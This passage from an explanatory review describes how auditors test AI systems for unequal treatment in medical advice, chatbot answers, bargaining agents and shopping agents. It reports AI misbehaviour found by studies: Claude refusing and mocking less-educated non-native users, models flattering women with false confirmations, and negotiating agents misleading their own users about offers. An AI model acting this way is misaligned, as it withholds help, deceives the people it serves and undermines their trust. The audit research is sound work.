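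That advice is sensible, but the study does not show that discussion caused the changes. The prompt for a single model forbade giving reasons, while the prompt for groups required it, so reasoning could account for some of the difference. The samples are also small. If half of the 488 people were women, changing the answers for five of them could move the accuracy gap by two points, which is about the difference between the first group and its members. The main comparison includes no estimate of how much the results vary by chance. The worst results are drawn from only 48 comparisons, with eight groups in two formats each compared with three members.

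The study also measured something different from a matched-application test. The researchers compared the accuracy of predictions about real men and women, and did not change the gender in any record to see whether the model's answer changed. If fewer of the women in the data earned over $50,000, a model that usually answered "no" would be right more often about women, even if it ignored gender.

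### Pain treatment

Young and Matthews carried out one of the broadest audits of medical decisions, on pain treatment, where human bias is well documented. In one emergency-department study they cite, women and men reported similar pain, but 45% of the women received an opioid, compared with 56% of the men. Many studies have also found that US doctors undertreat pain in Black and Hispanic patients.

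Their larger study tested 17 models in 24 configurations, which differed in settings such as whether the model reasoned before answering. The models rated patients' pain from 0 to 10 and made decisions about opioids. Most of the evidence comes from 50 clinician-written cases, which 17 of the configurations answered. Each case appeared with patients of four races and two sexes. In one condition, the text stated both race and sex. In the other, a first name replaced the stated race, and pronouns still showed the patient's sex.

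None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six differences were significant under a less strict correction applied within each configuration. In all six, the text stated the patient's race, and a Black patient received a higher pain rating or more offers of an opioid. When race was stated, Black patients' pain ratings were higher than white patients' in 15 of the 17 configurations, but typically by only 0.03 points.

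The choice of model mattered far more. Models differed widely in how often they recommended the higher opioid dose for the same white male patient. Google's Gemma 3 recommended it about 25 percentage points more often when it ran at full precision on a company's servers than when a compressed copy ran on a local computer. The two copies also used different software, so compression may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, a hospital that audits one copy can't assume the results apply to the other.

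The audit also shows how easily a test can miss bias or find bias that isn't there. In a pilot, each case included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied that number in 61% to 100% of answers, which left little room for bias to appear. In the final version, one model seemed to rate nearly everyone's pain higher than white men's. Most of this difference came from one of the two names used for white men, Greg Baker, which received lower ratings than any other name. If that had been the only white man's name, the audit could have reported a racial gap.

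The finding of equal treatment has limits. The expert answer in all 50 cases was to offer a low dose of an opioid, so the audit cannot show whether models prescribe opioids more often to some groups when an opioid is the wrong choice. Nine of the 17 configurations offered an opioid to at least 95% of the white male patients, which left little room for other groups to be offered one more often. The prompts were also short and clean, unlike real medical notes.

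### Emergency triage

Results are less reassuring for triage, the decision about which patients a hospital should see first, according to Young and Matthews' summary of recent audits. In their own earlier study, changing a patient's gender changed the triage decisions of five commercial models in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the models' decisions change when the same case is repeated. The lowest rate is within the range that Bellibatlu and colleagues found when clinical agents repeated a task. The highest is well above that range, but the models and tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

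Other triage audits changed details of the patient's history. In one, a single sentence of stigmatising language in the notes pushed models towards less aggressive treatment. Another used patients' actual outcomes to judge the priorities that models assigned. Mentioning a psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use or frequent visits led to harmful changes in priority, as did changing the patient's age. The audit found no such effect for race, language or insurance status.

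These results fit the findings on pain. Models may treat patients the same regardless of name but still give worse care to those whose notes mention homelessness or addiction. Such notes may be more common for some racial groups. An auditor of a triage agent should therefore vary the social details in the notes as well as the names. The auditor should also check the agent's priorities against medical outcomes, because a history of substance use is sometimes a good reason to treat a patient differently.

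## Testing whether an assistant serves its users equally

In a triage audit, the agent reads what hospital staff wrote about a patient, but people who ask a chatbot for advice give clues about themselves, often without meaning to. An auditor has to find out whether those clues lead to worse answers.

### How an assistant knows who is asking

An assistant learns about a user most directly from stored memory. ChatGPT can save a name that a user mentions in passing and use it in later chats, and users can also write a profile of themselves, called Custom Instructions. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) report in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, and that the name was the most common single note in its memory.

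A user's writing style and choice of topic also give clues to their social group. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) notes that people of different socio-economic status bring different topics to chatbots and write more or less abstract prompts. As with dialect, a model can react to these clues without identifying the user's group. When Tonneau and colleagues placed real earlier conversations before a question, their three models correctly identified Black users less than 2% of the time. Yet the prompt's reading level helped predict the answer in all nine combinations of model and topic, and the model's guess about the user's race helped in seven.

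The type of cue also mattered more than the group it suggested. Tonneau and colleagues measured how much each cue changed a model's answers compared with giving no cue. The changes for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, but the changes for users of the same race had a correlation of only 0.66 when the types differed. An auditor should therefore record the topic and reading level of each prompt as well as the group it is meant to suggest.

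### One request from several users

In the basic test, an auditor sends the same request with different user profiles, placing each profile where the product would put it, such as in memory or an earlier conversation. The auditor also sends the request without a profile, to show the effect of adding any profile at all. To test dialect, the auditor rewrites the request in different dialects without changing its meaning.

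The auditor then scores four things:

- **Accuracy:** how often the answer is right, on questions with a known answer.
- **Refusal:** how often the assistant declines to answer.
- **Tone:** whether raters who cannot see the profile find the answer condescending or dismissive.
- **Content:** what the assistant advises, such as a dollar figure or a visit to a doctor.

Refusals can make accuracy misleading if it is measured only on answered questions. Suppose an assistant answers all 100 of one user's questions and gets 85 right. It refuses 10 of another user's 100 questions and gets 81 of the remaining 90 right. Its measured accuracy is higher for the second user (90% against 85%), even though that user received fewer correct answers.

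The final answer may also hide how a model used the profile. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) found that references to the user's nationality were 21.6 percentage points less common in models' final answers to programming requests than in their written reasoning. A mention in the reasoning doesn't show that the code was worse, so the auditor still has to run the code.

### Useful adaptation and worse service

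Only some answers should depend on who the user is. Suppose an assistant's memory records that a user is a woman with coeliac disease, which makes gluten harmful to her. If she asks for a week of dinners, the plan should leave out ordinary bread and pasta. If she gives a job title, a city and her qualifications and asks what salary to request, the assistant should suggest the same figure it would give a man with the same details, and her disease shouldn't affect it either.

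An auditor needs to ask both questions, because an assistant that ignored its memory completely would pass the salary test but could still give her a dinner plan that makes her ill. For each question, the auditor should decide in advance whether a competent adviser acting in the user's interest would answer these two users differently.

It is sometimes hard to judge whether an assistant serves its users equally. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea may not be an emergency for most men but are heart attack symptoms for many women, so identical advice could be worse for women. Similarly, a plainer explanation can help someone with weak English, but not if it leaves out a warning, so the auditor should score completeness separately from reading level.

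### OpenAI's test with user names

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI took the first messages of 1.1 million chats by ChatGPT subscribers, removed personal details, and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. The names suggested two genders and four races. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the answers, so fewer people had to read private chats.

The study found no significant difference by gender or race in the accuracy, clarity or other aspects of quality of GPT-4o-mini's answers. The researchers also looked for harmful stereotypes in six models. The grader saw two answers, one given to a user with a woman's name and one to a user with a man's, without knowing which was which. It judged whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man, or the reverse, would reinforce a harmful stereotype.

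Such pairs also arise by luck. One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model chose each meaning half the time whatever the name, a quarter of pairs would give education to the woman and engineering to the man, and another quarter would do the opposite. The researchers therefore used the difference:

H = P(stereotyped pair) − P(reversed pair)

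In this example, H is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Across random chats, H for gender was below 0.1% for every model. It was higher for open-ended requests. It exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories, but it stayed below 1% on every task for the other five models.

Across tasks, rates for GPT-4o-mini were about twice as high when the name was stored in Memory as when it was stored in Custom Instructions. One possible reason is that the system prompt for Custom Instructions included a statement that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests.

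On selected tasks, stereotype rates were roughly 3 to 12 times as high before reinforcement learning, the last stage of post-training, as after it. Wang and colleagues found wider gaps after post-training, but they studied choices between job applicants, so the two findings don't conflict.

The gender results are the most reliable because the grader's ratings correlated strongly with people's (0.86). For comparisons of Hispanic and white names, the correlation was only 0.34. Because the study changed only the name, it could not detect differences in service that come from how users word their requests.

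### Salary advice

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, found larger differences when users stated their identity and asked about pay. The simulated user wrote a sentence such as "I am a female" and asked what salary to request for a junior or senior specialist's job in Denver. The researchers covered five fields, including law and medicine, and put each version of the question to each of four models 30 times.

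The researchers compared users by sex, ethnicity and migrant status. Of 400 pairs, 111 (27.8%) differed significantly, when chance would produce about 20. The advice often gave women lower figures than men, and mostly gave refugees lower figures than expatriates. The researchers then combined the traits with the highest averages into one profile and those with the lowest into another. The "Male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than the "Female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests.

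The last result shows how large the gap can become rather than its typical size, because the researchers chose the two profiles for being extreme. The question also gave no work history beyond "junior" or "senior". A model might take "expatriate" to mean someone with international experience, which would be a guess about qualifications as well as identity. The 30 runs used the same wording, so they show that the gaps are repeatable but not that they would persist if the question were rephrased.

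In another of their experiments, simulated users answered test questions and asked whether they were right. Where men and women got significantly different replies, the models told women more often that they were correct, even when their answers were wrong. This is a less obvious kind of bad service, because a student wrongly told that an answer is correct would feel encouraged but learn less.

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same new question to the end of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots, without stating the user's identity. The salary questions gave the user's education and experience. Llama 3 and Qwen3 recommended lower salaries to non-white users than to white users, and lower salaries to older users than to younger ones. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men. The largest average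 gap by ethnicity or gender was just over $400.

The researchers also asked the models whether users with particular symptoms should seek medical help. A doctor had confirmed that the right answers did not depend on the user's identity. Llama 3's answers differed significantly between Black and white users on just under half of these questions. That share probably overstates the problem, because the researchers had selected the medical questions on which each model was least certain. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so the result does not describe Black Americans in particular. Participants also chose their own topics, so some of the differences may come from what they discussed rather than how they wrote.

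Weeber and colleagues reused Kearney's questions and found the opposite pattern for age. When users stated their age, older users got recommendations up to $5,000 higher. The way the model learns a user's age may explain the reversal. Weeber and colleagues tested 24 combinations of task and trait (age, gender or race). Groups differed significantly in one combination when the system prompt contained a name, in nine when the model saw a real earlier conversation, and in 20 when users stated the trait in their message. They suggest that models treat such a statement as a request to take the trait into account.

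If so, Sorokovikova's results are a poor guide to what happens when an assistant knows only a name. Her team replies that the assistant's memory may already hold the facts that her simulated users stated, which is a reason for testing assistants with the notes a product actually stores. These studies also do not show what happens after the advice, such as whether a user who gets a lower figure asks an employer for less.

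### Memory and emotional reasoning

In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models whose memory contained much more than the user's name. They gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding designed for people. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model must choose what he most likely feels. The correct answer is joy, whatever the user's own circumstances, because the question is about Kevin.

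The researchers wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of thirty user profiles and put them in the system prompt. One pair contrasted a white male professor at an elite university, who had inherited money, with a Black woman who taught part-time at three colleges and sold blood plasma to pay for her research. To remove questions whose answer might reasonably depend on the user, the researchers asked people whether two users with such backgrounds would answer differently. They dropped any question for which at least 20% of judgements were "yes", which left 33 of the 42 questions.

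Adding a profile significantly changed the scores of 11 models, usually lowering them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six models.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
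| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Six models, including the first four in the table, gave disadvantaged users significantly less accurate answers than advantaged ones. Qwen2.5 7B showed the opposite pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave between three and four fewer correct answers out of 33 when it saw any user profile, and about one fewer still when the user was disadvantaged rather than advantaged. The model's larger fault was therefore using irrelevant information at all, which affected both groups.

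The score without a profile is based on only 33 questions, so one changed answer moves it by three points. Fang and colleagues report a fall of 0.7 points for DeepSeek-V3 as significant, but a fall that small is weak evidence of a general effect. Llama 3.2's fall of about 20 points is hard to dismiss.

A second experiment used 81 shorter profiles that combined age, gender, religion and race. No group got worse answers in every comparison. Mistral Large scored 6.1 points lower for Muslim users than for Christian users, while most other models showed smaller gaps or none. When users asked for advice about their own emotions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave women worse advice than it gave men, but the gap was about a third as large when the model reasoned before answering.

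The researchers wrote these profiles to differ in wealth, family, work and social connections all at once, so the study cannot show which detail caused the harm. It also cannot show how much harm a few ordinary notes would cause, because the profiles are much more detailed than a stored name.

### Education, weak English and dialect

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all answered the misconception questions less accurately for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English, and accuracy dropped most for users in both groups.

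Claude refused to answer less-educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. Its reply to one user described a question as seemingly "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's replies to less-educated users and in under 1% of those to highly educated users. Claude had often answered the same questions correctly for other users, so it was withholding information it could have provided.

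These models are now old. The researchers also acknowledge that a language model wrote most of the biographies and may have produced caricatures. The questions were always in standard English, so the study does not show how well a model understands someone who actually writes with difficulty.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) instead varied the dialect of the questions. Models were less accurate on average in non-standard dialects. Among questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy in Singaporean and African American English was 5 to 16 percentage points lower on one test and 7 to 20 points lower on another.

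Part of those drops would appear even if dialect had no effect. A model that knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses the rest from four options will get about 70 right, ten of them by luck. If rewording the questions only makes the model guess again, it will get about 62.5 of those 70 right, a drop of nearly 11 percentage points on those questions. The fall in accuracy across all questions is better evidence, though the models tested included small ones such as Gemma-2B. An auditor can measure the effect of rewording alone by also testing a paraphrase in standard English.

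Even an accurate assistant can serve dialect speakers badly when they want help with their own writing. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open-weight models favoured standard American English even when the user wrote in African American English. Grammar triggered this preference more strongly than any other feature of the dialect. The source texts were tweets, so the result may not carry over to speech or formal writing. To test a product that drafts messages, an auditor could have dialect speakers request small edits to their own texts, then count the changes they had not requested.

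## Testing what people get when agents bargain for them

A user who gets a poor answer from an assistant can still look elsewhere, but a bargaining agent agrees on a price for its principal, who may never see how it was negotiated. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use such agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026).

Suppose two students send agents to buy similar used bicycles, and one student pays $40 more. That student may have had a weaker agent or given it worse instructions, or the seller may have insisted on a higher price after learning that the buyer was an AI agent. An auditor has to tell these causes apart because each needs a different remedy.

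### Anthropic's marketplace

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let agents trade their belongings with one another. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each volunteer for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers shaped the agent's system prompt. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the workplace messaging service Slack without consulting anyone.

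The researchers ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants took a survey before learning about the two models and which market's deals they would carry out. That market was one of the two that used only Opus. Its agents had agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

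The same people offered the same goods in every market, so the researchers could compare how each person did with a strong agent and with a weak one.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller, same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
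| Price paid as a buyer, same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

These differences are not trivial, since the median price was $12. In one case, a seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

However, the price advantages nearly cancel out if both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, because the seller's agent adds $2.68 and the buyer's agent takes off $2.45. The blogger dgallitelli reports average prices from the mixed markets that are consistent with this. Opus sellers got $24.18 from Haiku buyers but only $18.63 from Opus buyers, while Haiku sellers got $19.69 from Haiku buyers and $18.84 from Opus buyers. These averages cover different goods, but they suggest that most of the harm fell on people whose Haiku agents bought from Opus agents. Opus agents may also have taken some of their extra deals from Haiku agents in the same market.

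### Whether people noticed

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Opus users were slightly more satisfied with their deals, but the difference was not significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them. Anthropic concludes that people with Haiku, the weaker model, did not notice their disadvantage.

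That conclusion is plausible, especially as the survey showed people their results from all four markets, a comparison ordinary customers don't get. But the evidence is weak because only 28 people took part, so the true share who would prefer the Opus results could be anywhere from about 42% to 76%. Averaging the fairness ratings could also hide a loss. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, someone who overpaid as a buyer and undercharged as a seller would give ratings on opposite sides of 4, and their average would look fair.

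The participants were also a small group of volunteers who worked together, knew the technology and had little reason to exploit one another. Both mixed markets were simulations, so the comparison between Opus and Haiku is based on deals that nobody carried out. This weakens the ratings more than the prices, because people were judging goods they would mostly never receive. Anthropic was also testing its own models, and it has not released the data, as dgallitelli points out.

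The price result has some independent support. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyer and seller agents haggled over real consumer products in a simulation, and weaker seller agents lost up to 14% of their profit.

### The person who writes the instructions

How people told their agents to bargain made little difference in Project Deal. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more for their goods, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once the researchers accounted for this, the effect was no longer significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less either. But people chose their own instructions rather than being assigned them at random, and a short interview gave skilled writers little chance to stand out.

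In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra gave the people writing instructions a much larger role. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for an agent buying a 2020 Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so every deal divided $4,000. Participants earned a bonus based on how much their agents won, and they could rehearse as often as they liked. The agents then bargained with other participants' agents. Another group bargained over the same car without agents.

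Deals between agents were at least as spread out as deals between humans, even though the agents ran on the same model. *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, eLLMo's company summary of the study, reports that the variance was 16.5% higher with agents. About 35% of the deals between humans split the money evenly, compared with 14% of the deals between agents.

In notes on a talk by Imas, Bronevetsky (2026) reports that who wrote the instructions accounted for 73% of the variation. Measured traits such as demographics and personality explained about 17%. The agents never saw these traits, so the traits must have affected the results through the instructions people wrote. When people bargained for themselves, women sellers got worse deals than men, but women's seller agents did better than men's. Imas and colleagues call the ability to make an agent pursue one's goals "machine fluency".

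The 73% may not measure a lasting skill. Each person wrote only one set of instructions for each role, so we cannot separate the effect of the person from the effect of that particular text, which might have been better or worse on another day. The link with personal traits is better evidence of a stable difference between people, but it is much smaller. A test of machine fluency should have each person write instructions for several deals and check whether the same people keep doing well.

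*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analysed more than 180,000 negotiations from a competition in which people designed and refined the agents' prompts. Agents that expressed gratitude, stayed positive and asked questions reached more deals and gained more from them, so good instructions may encourage this behaviour. The result is consistent with Project Deal, where aggression brought no benefit, although agents may have been friendlier partly because the bargaining was already going well.

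### Why a better model did not always help

Project Deal found a clear advantage for the stronger model, but Imas and colleagues report that better models made "not much of a difference". Anthropic acknowledges that the two studies are also in some tension over how much instructions matter.

Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. In the car experiment, both sides had the same facts and argued over a single price, and many participants had rehearsed their instructions. Agents in Project Deal had to use a short interview to decide what their principal would like, then find someone who owned it and judge what it was worth, which gives a stronger model more opportunity to help. It also matters whether one side or both sides get the better model, since Project Deal's estimates imply that upgrading everyone's model would barely change prices.

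The choice of model also affects the outcome. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Stronger models made fewer serious mistakes. The weakest tier agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest tier never did. Within OpenAI's family, the stronger model also got a larger share of the gains. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer took 37.9% of the gains and a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini took 35.2%.

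When models from different companies bargained, a model's strength was a poor predictor of whether it won. Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' best models, while Google's best model kept 48%. Opus and Haiku come from the same family, so Project Deal cannot show whether a stronger model from one company would beat a weaker one from another.

In Liang and Xu's study, instructions could also affect the outcome more than the choice of model. They told each agent how costly delay was, and this setting accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that their design could explain. A principal who knows to change such a setting may gain more than one who pays for a better model.

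### Advisers, coaches and delegates

People can also use an AI for only part of a negotiation. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using the same AI: an adviser that suggests a move and lets the person decide, a coach that comments on a move the person has drafted, and a delegate that makes the move itself. The 243 participants played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Everyone played one game with each kind of help and could ignore it on any turn.

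Although 44% of participants liked the adviser best and only 19% preferred the delegate, access to the delegate was the only kind of help that significantly increased a group's total gains. The AI's proposals created more value than human ones in every version, but people with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored them. Players who did not use the delegate gained 21.6% more when others used it, because it offered better trades. There was weaker evidence that players gained from using the delegate themselves.

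The difference between the delegate and the adviser could still be due to chance, even if the delegate's result is significant. The game also suited delegation, because the AI knew exactly what each chip was worth to the player. In Project Deal, by contrast, an agent bought one employee the same snowboard he already owned, a mistake that an adviser would have avoided by asking him first.

Other evidence suggests that a principal's involvement can help. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with simulated users. Agents that could consult a user won 13.7% more on average than agents with only a written description of the user's preferences. A conversation at the start gave about half that benefit, and a user who replied only with phrases such as "I'll leave it to you" gave none. The gains came mostly from haggling over money.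 The two games where players divided several kinds of goods are closer to Zhu's chip game, and they showed no clear gain.

Involvement also had a downside. In 14.3% of games, agents misled or pressured their own users, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the real one was $48. This misconduct was unrelated to how much the agents won, so an auditor who looked only at prices would miss it.

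### How people treat a bargainer labelled "AI"

Even a good agent with good instructions may get a worse deal because others see it as an AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested this with 2,234 people and no AI players. In each round, groups of three had 12 points to divide, and any two players could agree on a split that left the third with nothing. Each player saw the others labelled "Human" or "AI" but did not know their own label, so nobody could change their behaviour to suit it.

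In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by those labelled "Human". The gap began with the first offers. When human-labelled players could choose between one opponent of each kind, they offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players labelled "AI" were also left out of more agreements, but this accounted for only 29% of the gap. The other 71% came from worse terms in the agreements they joined. A company that checked only whether people were willing to deal with its agent would miss most of the loss.

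People were not clearly kinder when the money went to a person. The gap was £0.148 a round in groups whose instructions described the AI as acting for a human, compared with £0.160 in groups whose instructions described it as independent. The data don't rule out a modest improvement, but they give little reason to expect one. The gap also showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds with the same partners.

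Real agents do not bargain like people, so the cost of using one could be larger or smaller than 18%. The participants were also Americans playing a simple game online. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) instead have people bargain with a real GPT-based agent. In one condition, the agent's earnings could affect another participant. Neither experiment covers markets where both sides use agents, as they did in Project Deal.

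Sellers and websites can also refuse to deal with agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how online platforms block agents or give them worse access, often in secret. Some platforms have good reasons, such as heavy automated traffic, but many don't distinguish between a malicious program and an agent that a customer has sent to buy something.

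### Whether agents will widen or narrow gaps

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, use the title phrase for differences in power and outcomes that arise from unequal access to agents, or from differences in their quality and number. They divide the causes into three:

- **Availability** is whether someone can get and use an agent at all, given its price, the languages it supports and the skills it requires.
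- **Quality** covers an agent's reasoning, speed, reliability, access to other software and temperament.
- **Quantity** is how many agents someone can run. A dealer with a thousand agents could contact every person selling a car in a city within minutes, while a private buyer's single agent works through a few listings.

Sharp and colleagues argue that this differs from older gaps in access to computers or the internet because agents compete directly. A slow computer is still useful if a neighbour has a faster one, but a weak bargaining agent can lose money because the other side's agent is stronger. Project Deal's price results support this argument. The framework covers other people's treatment of agents in less detail, and it treats a user's skill as a factor in how much an agent is worth rather than as a separate dimension.

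Agents could also narrow existing gaps. Pattison and colleagues point out that rich people already pay lawyers, brokers and personal assistants to act for them, and that agents could bring similar help to everyone else. An agent could challenge an unfair charge, compare contracts or cancel a forgotten subscription. Sharp and colleagues add that agents could fill in the forms that keep some poorer people from claiming public benefits. The gender gap reversed in the car experiment, which shows that delegation can remove a disadvantage, although it seems to have created one for men in that case.

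How much a person is disadvantaged by having a weaker agent depends on whether the task creates value or only divides it. An agent that fills in a benefits form correctly is just as useful when other people have better agents, so cheap and widely available models should narrow the gap on such tasks. In a negotiation over a fixed sum, one side's gain is the other's loss, so even a good agent can lose to a better one. Many real negotiations both create and divide value. In Zhu's chip game, delegates found trades that also benefited other players, which the agents dividing $4,000 over a car could not do. If only companies can afford the best agents, customers could do worse in negotiations even as their own agents improve.

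### Swapping models and principals

To find out why some people get worse deals, an auditor can run the same negotiation many times, changing one thing at a time. The auditor first gives every principal the same goal and limits, as Imas and colleagues did, so that differences in the results cannot come from principals wanting different things. The auditor then gives each principal's instructions to every model. The table shows invented average savings for two buyers, measured against the dealer's price of $22,000.

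| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Amy's instructions | $1,400 | $1,900 |
| Ben's instructions | $2,000 | $2,100 |
| Gap between Amy and Ben | $600 | $200 |

The stronger model saves Amy $500 more and Ben $100 more. This shrinks the gap between them by two thirds, perhaps because the stronger model needs less guidance. If Ben had gained the $500 and Amy the $100, the stronger model would have helped the more skilled writer more and widened the gap. An auditor who tested only one model, or gave every model the same expert prompt, could not tell whether the stronger model narrowed or widened the gap. To compare groups, such as native and non-native speakers of English, the auditor needs many writers from each group and should count each writer as one case, however many negotiations their agent completes.

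Every agent tested has to face the same opponents. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) is a useful template because each of its fifteen agents met every other agent in both roles. One agent asked for money, and the other held $100 and was told to keep as much as possible. Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in how much changed hands, while which agent asked explained only 2%. A test that put these agents only in the asking role would have made them look much more alike than they were. The percentages depend on which agents take part, and were 22% and 4% without the most extreme ones.

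Swapping roles also changed the outcome in ordinary trade. When Liang and Xu paired the best models from different companies and reversed which one sold, the split of the gains shifted by 7 to 18 percentage points. An auditor should therefore report an agent's results as buyer and as seller separately, because an agent that is good at one may be bad at the other.

To measure how much worse a deal people get because their negotiator is an AI, the auditor keeps the messages the same and changes only whether the other side is told the sender is a person or an AI. This test needs human opponents if the product will deal with humans. The auditor should tell participants afterwards about any false labels.

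The auditor should score an agent by how much its principal gains compared with having no deal, counting failed negotiations as zero. If failed negotiations are left out, an agent that rejects all but very good deals will score well, even if it rarely reaches one. The auditor should also count the deals that leave the principal worse off than no deal, and compare what the agent told its principal with what the other side offered. If the product lets users step in during a negotiation, some test runs should include real users who do so.

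## Testing shopping agents and sponsored recommendations

Agents that bargain can change a price, but most online shopping means choosing among products at fixed prices. Sellers and websites have a reason to influence the agent rather than the customer when the agent makes that choice. A company can also pay to influence an assistant's advice when the customer makes the choice. Auditors can test an agent that buys by changing what it sees and recording what it picks, but they need human shoppers to test an assistant that advises.

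### What a label is worth in money

Economists often describe a choice among products with a logit model. It gives each product a score, called its utility, which adds up everything that makes the agent more or less likely to pick it:

U = (effect of position) + (effect of labels) + (weight × rating) − (weight × price) + (everything else about the product)

The chance that the agent picks product j out of n products is then

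P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(Uₙ)]

Suppose an agent chooses between two identical kettles, so each has a 50% chance of being chosen. One seller adds a "Best seller" label, which raises that kettle's utility by 0.5. Since exp(0.5) is about 1.65, its chance rises to 1.65/(1.65 + 1), or 62%. If each 1% of price subtracts 0.1 from utility, raising the labeled kettle's price by 5% returns its chance to 50%. The label's price-equivalent is therefore 5%, or $2 on a $40 kettle.

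A price-equivalent depends on how strongly price affects the agent's choices, but not on how many rivals a product has. Among eight identical kettles, the same label would raise the chance of a sale from 12.5% to 19%, but it would still be worth a 5% price cut. If each 1% of price subtracted only 0.05, the label would be worth a 10% cut.

### What moves an agent that buys

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to estimate these effects. Each page showed eight Amazon products of one kind, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. An agent looked at the page and bought one product for a typical person. For each of eight kinds of product, the researchers made 500 versions of the page, randomly changing the positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels.

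The table shows how much a seller could raise a product's price without losing sales if the product gained each feature. A negative number is the price cut needed to offset a label that makes the agent less likely to choose the product.

| Feature | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | +92% | +65% | +138% |
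| Rating 0.1 stars higher | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

The largest price-equivalents are rough because the researchers rarely changed a price by more than half, and they doubled the price of only about one product in a hundred. A figure near 100% therefore depends on the assumption that the agents would react to very large price rises in the same way as to small ones.

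The agents were slightly less likely to choose products labeled as sponsored, but for all three, being in the top row raised a product's chances by more than the label lowered them. A seller who pays for a place at the top would therefore still gain sales, even with an honest label.

The best position for a product on the page depended on the agent. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. If all eight products were identical, Claude would choose the bottom-right one 4.5% of the time and each of the middle two in the top row more than 23% of the time. Strong position effects, like those among job applicants, also appeared when the agents received a plain text list instead of a picture of the page.

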